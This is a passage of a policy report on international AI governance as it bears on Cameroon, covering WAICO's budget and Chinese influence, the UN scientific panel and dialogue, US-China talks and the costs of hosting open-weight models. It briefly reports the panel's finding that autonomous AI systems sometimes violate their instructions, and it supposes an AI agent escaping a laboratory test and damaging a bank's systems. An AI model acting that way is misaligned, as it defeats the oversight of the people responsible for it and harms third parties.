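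- China would pay 50/191 of the budget, or about €2.6 million.
- Cameroon would pay 1/191, or about €52,000.

Cameroon's share would be more than the €38,000 that the previous section estimated for a year of serious work in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and it would cover only the membership fee. Cameroon would still have to send someone to Shanghai, or find someone in Yaoundé willing to join an online meeting at two in the morning, which is nine in the morning in Shanghai.

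WAICO's other income needs more scrutiny than the fees. The organisation may accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A cloud provider that sells AI in Africa could offer to fund a training programme there. The programme might be good, but the Council would need to know who chose the teachers and the software.

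WAICO may also keep revenue from "cooperative projects", which Magliveras presumes means paid services. If WAICO earned a commission on deals made through its matching platform, its staff would have a financial reason to encourage purchases of products whose standards WAICO was also aligning. The Council could avoid this problem by charging a flat listing fee or no fee.

### Would China control it?

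Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, wrote one of the most detailed criticisms two months before the signing. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) argued that China sees AI governance as a way to strengthen state control rather than protect individual freedoms. Basu expected China to use WAICO first to build agreement among a smaller group of countries, then to coordinate their positions at the United Nations.

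The agreement is compatible with this prediction. It lists convergence with the UN's work as one of the organization's functions, and a group of 37 governments that has settled its position in advance would have an advantage in any UN negotiation. But the rich countries of the G7 coordinate in the same way. The positions the members would agree on matter more, and the agreement leaves these open. Its purposes include AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy", which nearly any government could accept.

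Basu also wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing. That is no longer literally true, because some have since signed the treaty. However, even if all 38 founding members were developing countries, they would equal less than a third of the 134 members of the Group of 77. According to Basu, about 80 countries and UN bodies belong to an informal group on AI capacity building that China and Zambia lead at the UN, so many governments that joined that group had not signed the treaty by November.

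Signing also commits a country to little. It does not make the country a full member, and the agreement requires hardly anything even of those that ratify it. Several signatories have remained open to working with other partners. Kenya had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Cameroon's state telecoms company was in talks with Amazon in the same month as the ceremony. This fits Basu's broader view that developing countries want to work with several powers at once. Ratifications and payments will be better evidence of support for China's plans than signatures.

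Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, is more worried. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of short comments published by CEIAS, a Slovak research institute, he describes WAICO as one of several parallel institutions through which China promotes a model of governance free of human rights law. He argues that WAICO can promote this model without replacing other organisations. It can bring officials together and train them until Chinese practice seems normal, he says, and they can then defend that practice in more powerful bodies.

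China's foreign ministry says that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which include respect for human rights. A member that objected to a guideline on surveillance could cite those purposes. But there is no sign of a specific duty to protect privacy or free expression, or of a court or committee where a citizen could complain.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a stronger commitment because it obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that the European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, although Magliveras writes that nobody has.

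Caster calls Serbia's signature a wake-up call for Europe. By the time the comment appeared on 4 August, Georgia had signed WAICO's agreement too. Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024. A government can support both, since WAICO's agreement does not require members to reject other rules. Supporting both would become difficult only if Georgia ratified the convention and WAICO then recommended something the convention forbids.

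Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the institute, doubts that WAICO is mainly about rules and, in the same collection, calls it "an institutionalized container for AI-related activities already happening bilaterally", such as training and cooperation centres. Norms may spread with Chinese equipment and models rather than through documents. Blablová is probably right about what WAICO will do first, because the priorities Chinese officials have described so far are mostly things China already offers to individual countries.

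Caster and Blablová disagree less than they seem to, since both expect Chinese practice to spread through training and technology without depending on a formal vote. If they are right, a bloc of 13 African votes would protect its members from unwelcome Council decisions but not from the influence of training courses or default settings. A third contributor, the economist Alicia García Herrero, focuses on China's commercial interest in making its open-weight models the global default.

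SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce genuine pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". SESEC is a European standards project, so it has an interest in the answer, because European and Chinese standards compete for the same foreign markets. It is unsure because most members have limited technical abilities. Delegates who cannot judge a draft will tend to accept it, and WAICO's first drafts would probably come from the Secretariat in Shanghai or from Chinese experts.

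Two measures from the previous section would help with this problem much more than the voting rules do. Members could insist that two people from different countries lead each working group, as at the committee that wrote ISO 26000, and they could publish drafts early enough for a small ministry to consult its hospitals and companies. The leadership rule would have to require that one leader come from outside the host country, because China, the host, calls itself a developing country and could fill a post reserved for one.

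Supporters emphasise that WAICO is open to all. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table" and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading international institution on AI. China also argues for the organisation on the grounds that developing countries are excluded elsewhere. The state newspaper Economic Daily's commentary *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) complains that they are seriously underrepresented in AI governance.

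Xinhua's claim that WAICO is the first organisation of its kind is reasonable. ITU is much older and nearly every state belongs to it, but AI is only part of its work, and the OECD's partnership on AI has no founding treaty. The claim to openness is also mostly sound, because the agreement sets no political or economic criteria for membership. However, the Council must approve each applicant, and a third of the members could block one. WAICO therefore offers Cameroon a seat and probably an equal vote. The rules of procedure will determine whether Cameroon also has a share in drafting.

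### Ratification and the first rules

China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. The decision is a single sentence with no reservations, according to the text in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify, so the agreement still needed two more ratifications to take effect. The ministry still described WAICO as an organisation in preparation. SESEC had reported after the summer signatures that WAICO's leadership was not yet settled.

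WAICO could start work quickly, judging by the International Organization for Mediation, which China set up in Hong Kong to settle disputes between states and companies. Governments signed its founding convention in May 2025, and it opened that October. Its first secretary-general was Teresa Cheng, a former justice secretary of Hong Kong. If WAICO follows this example, its first head will also come from the host country. The head of the Secretariat may have more influence over daily work than the Council's chair, who changes with elections, but the published accounts of the agreement do not describe how the members will choose the head.

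If Cameroon ratified early, it would have a vote when the Council adopts its rules of procedure, financial regulations and scale of contributions. A country that ratifies a year later could propose changes, but they would need a two-thirds majority if there were no consensus. In Cameroon, the president ratifies treaties, but those on subjects reserved to the legislature also need parliament's approval.

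Ratifying early also has drawbacks. Cameroon would commit itself before knowing its annual contribution, and leaving would take at least a year. With few members, each would also pay a larger share. If only China and two one-unit countries belonged, Cameroon would pay 1/52 of the budget, almost four times its share in the example with 37 members, though the budget would presumably be smaller. The government could reduce this risk by asking China, before it ratifies, to cover most of the cost of the first years, and by agreeing with other African signatories to ratify at the same time. Ten African founders with a common draft of the rules would outnumber China and the other early members at the Council's first meeting.

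## The United Nations panel, dialogue and training network

Cameroon has been a member of the United Nations since 1960, so it can take part in the UN's work on AI without ratifying a treaty or paying a new fee. Developing countries also have a large majority in the General Assembly. But the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding on governments or companies, and the United States opposes the UN's involvement in the subject.

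### What resolution 79/325 created

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Governments had promised both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy.

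The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out how the UN chooses them:

- The Secretary-General publishes an open call. The first one drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations.
- The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, considering their expertise, region and gender, as well as nominations from governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible.
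- The Assembly appoints them.

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office also reviewed the candidates for the first panel.

The panel publishes one summary report a year, plus briefs on particular themes. It reviews existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can report that a safeguard works badly but cannot tell governments to replace it. It is not allowed to cover military AI. The resolution gives it no power to inspect a model or demand documents from a company.

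The dialogue lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Governments do not vote on the summary, so none has to accept it.

The resolution provides no new money. UN staff support both bodies within existing budgets, and the Assembly encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, for example to travel costs for delegates from developing countries. Cameroonian officials have a right to attend, but the resolution does not guarantee funding for their travel.

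### Who sits on the panel

The table counts the members by nationality, using the list published by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The last column shows how many seats each group would have if seats were allocated in proportion to the number of member states.

| UN regional group | Seats | Share of seats | Seats in proportion to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 11 |
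| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 25% | 11 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 5 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% | 6 |

The Western group has two and a half times its proportional share. By population, Africa's eight seats are about right, while Asia, with more than half of the world's people, has far too few. The panel is still much more mixed than the groups that wrote the early international texts on AI, but it has no members from Cameroon or anywhere else in Central Africa.

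Counting members by where they work shifts the balance further. Over half are based in Europe and North America, including nine in the United States and four in Britain, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. At least four of the eight Africans worked at universities outside the continent when they joined: Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie in Canada, Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso in Luxembourg, and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt in Zurich.

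It would be unfair to discount them for this, because many African researchers move abroad for funding and computing power, and they often keep close ties with colleagues at home. But someone who works in Princeton is less likely to know how an X-ray program performs with an old machine and an unreliable power supply. The panel could make up for this by consulting outside experts, which the resolution allows.

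Some members also have ties to companies or governments. Wang Jian, one of the two Chinese members, built Alibaba's cloud business and now runs a research institute with government backing. Semafor reported that during the week of the Geneva dialogue he joined Chinese officials and executives who were pitching open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere. Some members from Western countries worked for Google DeepMind or Salesforce when the Assembly appointed them. All 40 members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, but people can favour an employer's products without being told to.

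Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so. The resolution does not provide for public access to the disclosures. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* compares this with practice elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency publishes a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

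The same article criticises the panel's funding. The panel warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries, but its donors are three rich countries, Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. There is no sign that the donors influenced the findings, several of which are inconvenient for technology companies. The more practical danger is that a donor stops paying. The General Assembly could fund the panel from the UN's regular budget instead, but this would need a two-thirds majority if members did not all agree, and the UN is already short of cash.

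### The American objection

The Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international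 bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

This is weak as a legal argument. The General Assembly's duties under the UN Charter include promoting cooperation on economic, social, educational and health matters, all of which AI affects. The panel has no power to regulate anything, and the United States had not demanded a vote on the resolution itself six months earlier.

The political worry makes more sense. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted a climate treaty two years later. A government that wants no treaty on AI has reason to object even to a harmless first step. American officials may also doubt that a body with members from China and Russia can assess American companies fairly. Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine supported the panel itself but objected to the Russian member's links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

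Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there was a vote at all. The bloc wanted international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. China asked the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". Iran wanted the panel to hear developing countries and give them impartial scientific advice.

The majority exercised real power in the vote, since the leading AI country objected and lost. But 72 member states, more than a third, cast no vote. Small missions in New York often have to choose between meetings on the same afternoon, so an equal vote is worth less to a government with three diplomats than to one with a hundred.

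### What the panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July that covers far more than the position of developing countries. The members found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and they found growing evidence that such systems sometimes violate their instructions. They also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

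The panel reached a conclusion about inequality close to that of Minette Libom Li Likeng, Cameroon's minister. Its members wrote that the divide involves both access to AI and the capacity to influence how it develops. A country that relies on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access and still lose practical control over "standards, safeguards and local fit".

Several findings support this:

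- American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35. The rest of the world produced 13.
- People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI for a small fraction of them. Over 1,000 languages now have enough data and digital use for AI systems to include them properly.
- Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English.

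Machine translation has made alarming errors with Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turning smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The panel concluded that AI is not ready for high-stakes uses unless it has been tested for the language and culture concerned.

The panel also reported that AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Existing clinics followed up the patients who needed treatment, and the panel found that measurable benefits generally depended on such follow-up care. The hospital in Yaoundé with tuberculosis software would need the same, because patients whose X-rays are flagged as suspicious benefit only if they get the next test.

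The report is less reliable on governance. It repeats a common misreading of the UN's 2024 count when it describes the 118 countries counted as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The members admit that evidence on whether governance measures work is limited. They plan briefs on that question, the environment and child safety.

According to Brookings, the panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they have to keep a balance, because governments ignore science that takes no account of politics and nobody trusts science that politicians control. Oweke previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

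This restraint is a disadvantage for developing countries, since a recommendation to test medical AI locally would be easier to quote than a finding. But a Cameroonian engineer in an ISO working group could still cite the finding to support a clause on local testing, and it would carry more weight there than one hospital's complaint. A government that required such testing by law could also cite it in a World Trade Organization dispute, where scientific evidence counts. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (South Centre, 2026), Danish expects the panel to shape the evidence that governments everywhere rely on. If so, the panel's choice of which African hospitals and languages to study next may matter more to Cameroon than a speech at the dialogue.

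### The first dialogue, in Geneva

More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations came to Geneva for the dialogue in July 2026, according to CADE. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the number of countries at more than 170, but the UN counts 163.

Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system of AI governance. He proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. The European Commission's Roberto Viola warned against a race to the bottom. The United States took part but did not send a senior official. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke for it about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty.

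Six months of consultations had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two priorities overlap. For example, an engineer in Yaoundé who can test an X-ray program on local patients adds to the country's capacity and makes the hospital safer.

Developing countries and their organisations asked mainly for the means to build and govern AI themselves. The co-chairs recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. The South Centre wanted governments' existing promises backed by financing and measurable progress. Costa Rica made one of the more precise proposals, "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. As Chatham House explains it, countries would agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk, and common ways to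 document systems and report incidents. A small developer could then show that it complies with several countries' rules without paying for a new certificate each time.

This request is modest and could succeed. Nobody would have to give up a law, and a Cameroonian software firm would benefit as much as a European one. The risk is that the shared categories would be the European Union's, simply because it already has a detailed set.

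The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity and weigh the risks.
- Gaps in infrastructure, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
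- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring everyone together.

The second comes closest to what the minister asked for in Shanghai ten days later. But none of the four commits a government to a specific sum of money or a deadline, and hardly any government would have reason to oppose them.

Two days also leave participants little time to persuade one another. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have taken over eight hours, out of perhaps twelve hours of meetings. Civil society groups faced further obstacles, and asked for help with visas for participants from the Global South and for some of the plenary slots for developing countries to go to civil society, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

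In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, see the dialogue as a rare opportunity at a time when other channels for cooperation are shrinking. At a private meeting of AI policy specialists that Brookings helped to organise in July, some called the Geneva dialogue the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

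The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, could matter more. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as the new co-chairs. Unlike their predecessors, they must also hold consultations at which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The result will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where governments may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

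The common understandings will be the first text in this process whose wording governments negotiate, and so Cameroon's first chance to take part in drafting, though they will not be binding. A sentence on testing medical AI in the countries that use it would have a reasonable chance of being included if Cameroon submitted it early with the support of other African missions. The resolution does not say what happens if governments fail to agree, so a determined objection from the United States could delay or weaken the text.

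### The training network

On 5 July 2026, the day before the dialogue, research centres from several continents launched the UN-supported Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Its members aim to share AI training and resources. The UN's expert advisory body had recommended such a network in 2024. In 2025, governments including Saudi Arabia, Kenya, China and India promised to explore it, and Cisco and Oracle offered to help with training, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*.

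Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* listed 14 member countries in the network in February 2026. *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (Zong, 2026) reports 19 by the launch, with nearly 30 centres and organisations. The African Union and institutions from Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya and Senegal signed the cooperation framework at the launch. Rwanda and South Africa were on the February list, but Cameroon was not on that list or among the signatories.

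The network operates through a "contribution list". Joseph Wafula, who directs an AI centre in Kenya, explained at the Shanghai forum that members list the resources they can provide, so that everyone can match what is on offer to what they need. Kenya is among the first places to use the list.

Suppose a Cameroonian university joined and asked for help with the X-ray software in Yaoundé. The hospital needs someone to compare the program's scores with laboratory results from a few hundred local patients, then choose a threshold that misses few cases without sending too many healthy people for further tests. The university would look for a member offering medical statistics or training in evaluation. The German member, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, comes fairly close. It trains local experts to assess independently how AI applications affect the public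 good, according to HIIG (2026).

The weakness of this arrangement is that a list of contributions starts from what members want to give, and members tend to offer what they have plenty of. A cloud company will more readily offer credits for its own cloud than lend a statistician for three months. If no member offers what the hospital needs, the list shows the gap but does not fill it. The network could reduce this problem by publishing members' unmet requests next to their offers, which would also show donors where to spend.

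Money is the larger problem. Members pool their own expertise, computing capacity, data and training materials, but there appears to be no common budget. Guterres has called for a separate $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy, told the Shanghai forum that worldwide AI-related investment was approaching $1 trillion this year. The fund would equal about 0.3% of that. According to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026), Guterres said at the same conference that many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of the private money. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, $3 billion would come to about $22 million each, enough to pay several dozen engineers for many years but not to buy a large data centre.

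A Chinese university led the drafting of the network's rules too, though with partners from developing countries and under UN oversight. Fudan University's AI governance centre, which hosted the minister's forum, led the preparatory work, including the plans for an interim secretariat and the first drafts of the operating rules, according to Zong's article on the university's website. Institutions from Senegal, India and other countries helped to develop the network. The network is still setting up its structures, and HIIG joined partly to help with this. A Cameroonian institution that joined now could still influence the rules with little effort.

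In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* (2026), an interviewer asked Mehdi Snene, a senior adviser to Gill, whether the network could fill the gaps left by other international bodies. Snene replied that no single initiative could fill every gap and called the network "an essential starting point". He added that it must produce measurable projects and not exist just for the sake of networking. A fair measure would be how many requests from poorer members the network has met by the 2027 dialogue, and how long they took.

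### Equal votes and the talks between Washington and Beijing

Universal membership gives Cameroon practical as well as symbolic influence. The Group of 77's 134 members make up 69% of the General Assembly, enough for the two-thirds majority that important questions require. If they agree, they can create a body, appoint its members and give it a budget over the objections of any great power. The panel's appointment was an example of part of this power.

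They have little power outside the UN. Suppose the group wanted AI companies to publish how their models perform in African languages. The panel could report the problem, governments could discuss it at the dialogue, and the Assembly could pass a resolution asking companies to publish. A company in California or Hangzhou could ignore all three. Only its own government, or a government whose market it needs, could force it to publish. As Chatham House writes, the dialogue cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

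Some of the UN's own activities are also selective. In the same week as the dialogue, ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission met for the first time. It has about 44 members, including the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commission cannot make rules either, but a president who can talk directly to the head of Nvidia may gain more than a minister who speaks for three minutes in a plenary.

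Meanwhile, the United States and China have begun to discuss AI directly. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

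No other country has a seat there, and the agenda includes military AI, which resolution 79/325 excludes from both the panel and the dialogue. Other UN meetings do discuss autonomous weapons but have not yet produced a treaty. The incident channel could leave smaller countries uninformed. If an AI agent escaped from a test in an American laboratory and damaged a bank's systems in Douala, China might learn of it through the channel, but no one would be required to tell Cameroon.

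There is a good case for the two governments to talk alone. Companies in their countries build nearly all of the most capable models, so an agreement between them could reduce the greatest dangers faster than negotiations among 193 states. That would benefit everyone, including Cameroon. Specialists at the Brookings meeting doubted that the UN would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on specific issues.

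Other countries can win changes to an agreement drafted by two powers. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to an 18-nation committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons, notably Mexico, won stronger commitments on disarmament talks and on access to peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers agreed because the treaty would have been nearly useless without those countries' signatures.

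Whether developing countries could do the same with AI depends on what the United States and China want to control. Few other countries would need to sign an agreement limiting the training of the largest models. Measures against chip smuggling, or against the misuse of open-weight models that anyone can download, would need many governments to cooperate, and those governments could ask for something in return. A first request that would be easy to grant is for warnings about incidents that affect their citizens, and they could make it together in the consultations before the May 2027 dialogue.

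## Chinese and American offers of AI technology to developing countries

The United States and China hold talks on AI that are closed to other countries, and they also compete to supply those countries with the technology. China offers training, a weather-warning system and models that anyone can download. The United States offers packages of chips, cloud services and software. Cameroon's minister complained in Shanghai about consuming foreign technology passively. A ministry that replaces an American chatbot with a Chinese one is still a passive consumer unless it adapts and tests the product and can keep it running if the supplier withdraws.

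### China's package of July 2026

On the day of the minister's speech, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised AI application centres with six regional groups, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Arab League, and said China would enable 30 countries to use MAZU, its AI weather-warning system.

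The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year. If China divided them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each country would get seven or eight places a year, or about 37 over the whole pledge. Cameroon's draft AI strategy aims to train 60,000 people, and 37 places would cover 0.06% of them. Chinese government seminars for foreign officials usually last two or three weeks, so each country's trainees would receive roughly 20 weeks of teaching a year between them.

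Training seven people a year could still help a ministry with five AI engineers, if the trainees learned to test medical software or negotiate a cloud contract. But Xi did not say who would choose the trainees or write the syllabus. A place on a course about using Alibaba's cloud would count the same as a place on a course about auditing it.

China can probably provide the 5,000 places. It trained nearly 1,000 people from more than 100 developing countries and regions in early-warning technology between 2024 and April 2026, according to Meteorological Technology International. China Daily's *Chinese solution provides 'early warnings for all'* reported that China's weather service has promised to train another 2,000 over three years, with 100 scholarships and 50 posts for visiting scholars. If some of those 2,000 count towards the 5,000, fewer places will be left for regulators.

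MAZU combines satellite and radar data with weather models and AI. By August 2026, seven countries, including Ethiopia and Djibouti, had their own versions, and more than 40 had tried it through the cloud, according to Jiefang Daily's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026). The promise of 30 countries is therefore ambiguous. China had met the target before Xi announced it if cloud access counts, but 23 countries remain if each is to get its own version.

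The version for Djibouti is the most detailed example. An upgrade due by the end of 2026 reduces the forecast grid from 9 km to 3 km. The forecast covers the next three days and updates every six hours. Djibouti is more than a passive consumer, because it and Shanghai's weather service jointly developed an AI agent for the port of Doraleh. The agent forecasts conditions at particular cranes and shipping channels and can send warnings directly to workers. 中新网's *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* (2026), a Chinese state media commentary, describes a docker there who now learns of storms 24 hours ahead. A record of missed storms and false alarms would be better evidence of how well the warnings work.

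China launched a MAZU device in July that receives data from its FengYun satellites and processes them with AI, according to WMO's *CMA unveils MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box to boost global early warning capabilities* (2026). An African weather service that used it would still depend on foreign infrastructure, as most weather services do. African forecasters have used European satellite data for decades, so a service that kept both sources would be safer than one that switched to the Chinese data.

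The application centres are harder to assess because Xi gave no budget for them. One with ASEAN already exists, according to *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South* by IDSA, an Indian defence think tank. IDSA argues that such networks also give China varied data and a place to test its models, which partly makes up for American restrictions on chips. Host countries could therefore ask for something in return, such as the test results.

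### The action plan and its clause on standards

On the same day, China's planning agency and other departments issued an action plan covering eight areas, from data and computing power to ethics, according to China's State Council (2026). The plan offers developing countries affordable computing services and support in adapting open models to local needs. The computing services could be valuable, since low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to World Bank figures quoted by 中新网. The plan, which takes up about a page in the Chinese text printed by Beijing News, gives no prices or quantities.

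Its sixth item, the "Joint Development of Rules and Standards Initiative", goes beyond coordinating existing standards and says that countries should jointly build a system of AI standards and promote new and revised international ones. That could give Cameroon a share in drafting, but the item does not mention a committee, a procedure or money for delegates. IDSA reports that Xi instructed officials in April 2025 to work with countries of the Global South on writing standards, so a Cameroonian request to co-lead a project would be consistent with his policy.

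The consultancy Trivium China, in *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026), interprets the plan as a list of tasks for WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai, although the plan does not name the organisation. If so, WAICO's Council could decide who does the drafting.

The fifth item proposes common occupational standards and a system for certifying skills. It may affect people sooner than the sixth. If employers began to require the certificate, and governments required it in public tenders, whoever wrote its syllabus would influence which tools engineers in Douala learned.

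### What an open-weight model lets a country do

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model launched just before the Shanghai conference. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so customers can use those models only by sending requests over the internet.

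A ministry with its own copy of a model can run it without letting patients' records leave the building. It can fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of examples, such as medical conversations in Fulfulde, a language of northern Cameroon. It can also test the model as often as it likes without asking the supplier. Inspecting the model's weights is of limited use, because researchers still understand only part of how they produce an answer.

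The ministry cannot tell from the weights which medical texts the model learned from or whose personal data they contained. It cannot rebuild the model from scratch either, because that would take the training data, the full training method and far more computing power than Cameroon has. It also has no right to the next version. A downloaded copy keeps working, but it contains no information from after its training, and its faults remain until someone corrects them.

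For many tasks a much smaller model is enough. The director of Cameroon's IT agency told Semafor that the country was piloting a small model for civil servants, trained on government data and running on an IBM mainframe. Tanzania is developing a model that local start-ups can build on, using either Chinese or American AI. Nkundwe Mwasaga, the Tanzanian official in charge, said that America "leads the pack" and China was catching up, although Chinese companies had built his country's fibre network.

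### What hosting a large model would cost

If a Cameroonian ministry gave 5,000 staff an AI assistant and each person sent it 20 requests a day on 220 working days, the ministry would make 22 million requests a year. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. At 2,000 tokens per request and 500 per answer, the ministry would send 44 billion tokens a year and receive 11 billion.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would take up 1.4 terabytes if the ministry stored each one in four bits (half a byte). A server with eight top-end chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, has about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves room for the documents that people are working on. During office hours the server would have to produce about 1,700 tokens a second on average, which it could probably manage, with delays at busy times.

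All prices below are assumptions.

| Cost per year | Open model on the ministry's own server | Closed model over the internet | Open model rented over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server (€500,000 over four years) | €125,000 | | |
| Electricity and cooling | €26,000 | | |
| Two engineers | €32,000 | | |
| Maintenance and backup power | €40,000 | | |
| Tokens sent | | €132,000 (€3 per million) | €26,000 (€0.60 per million) |
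| Tokens received | | €165,000 (€15 per million) | €28,000 (€2.50 per million) |
| Total | €223,000 | €297,000 | €54,000 |

At these prices, hosting is cheaper than the closed model only if each staff member sends more than 15 requests a day. With 500 staff instead of 5,000, the closed model would cost about €30,000, while the server would cost nearly as much as before. Adding a second server to cover breakdowns would make hosting the most expensive choice even for 5,000 staff.

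Renting the open model is by far the cheapest option in this example, because the hosting company spreads its hardware over many customers. Clients of Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, seem to have made the same calculation. Its chief executive said that clients who had planned to run open models on their own servers were gradually switching to paid online access, according to DigitalToday. A ministry that rents gives up some of the independence that open weights offer, but it can usually switch to another host that offers the same model.

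Cost alone is therefore a poor reason for a ministry to buy the server. Confidentiality and protection against losing the service are better reasons. A ministry could spend less by renting a large model for ordinary letters and translations and keeping a small one on its own computers for medical records.

### Who uses Chinese models in Africa

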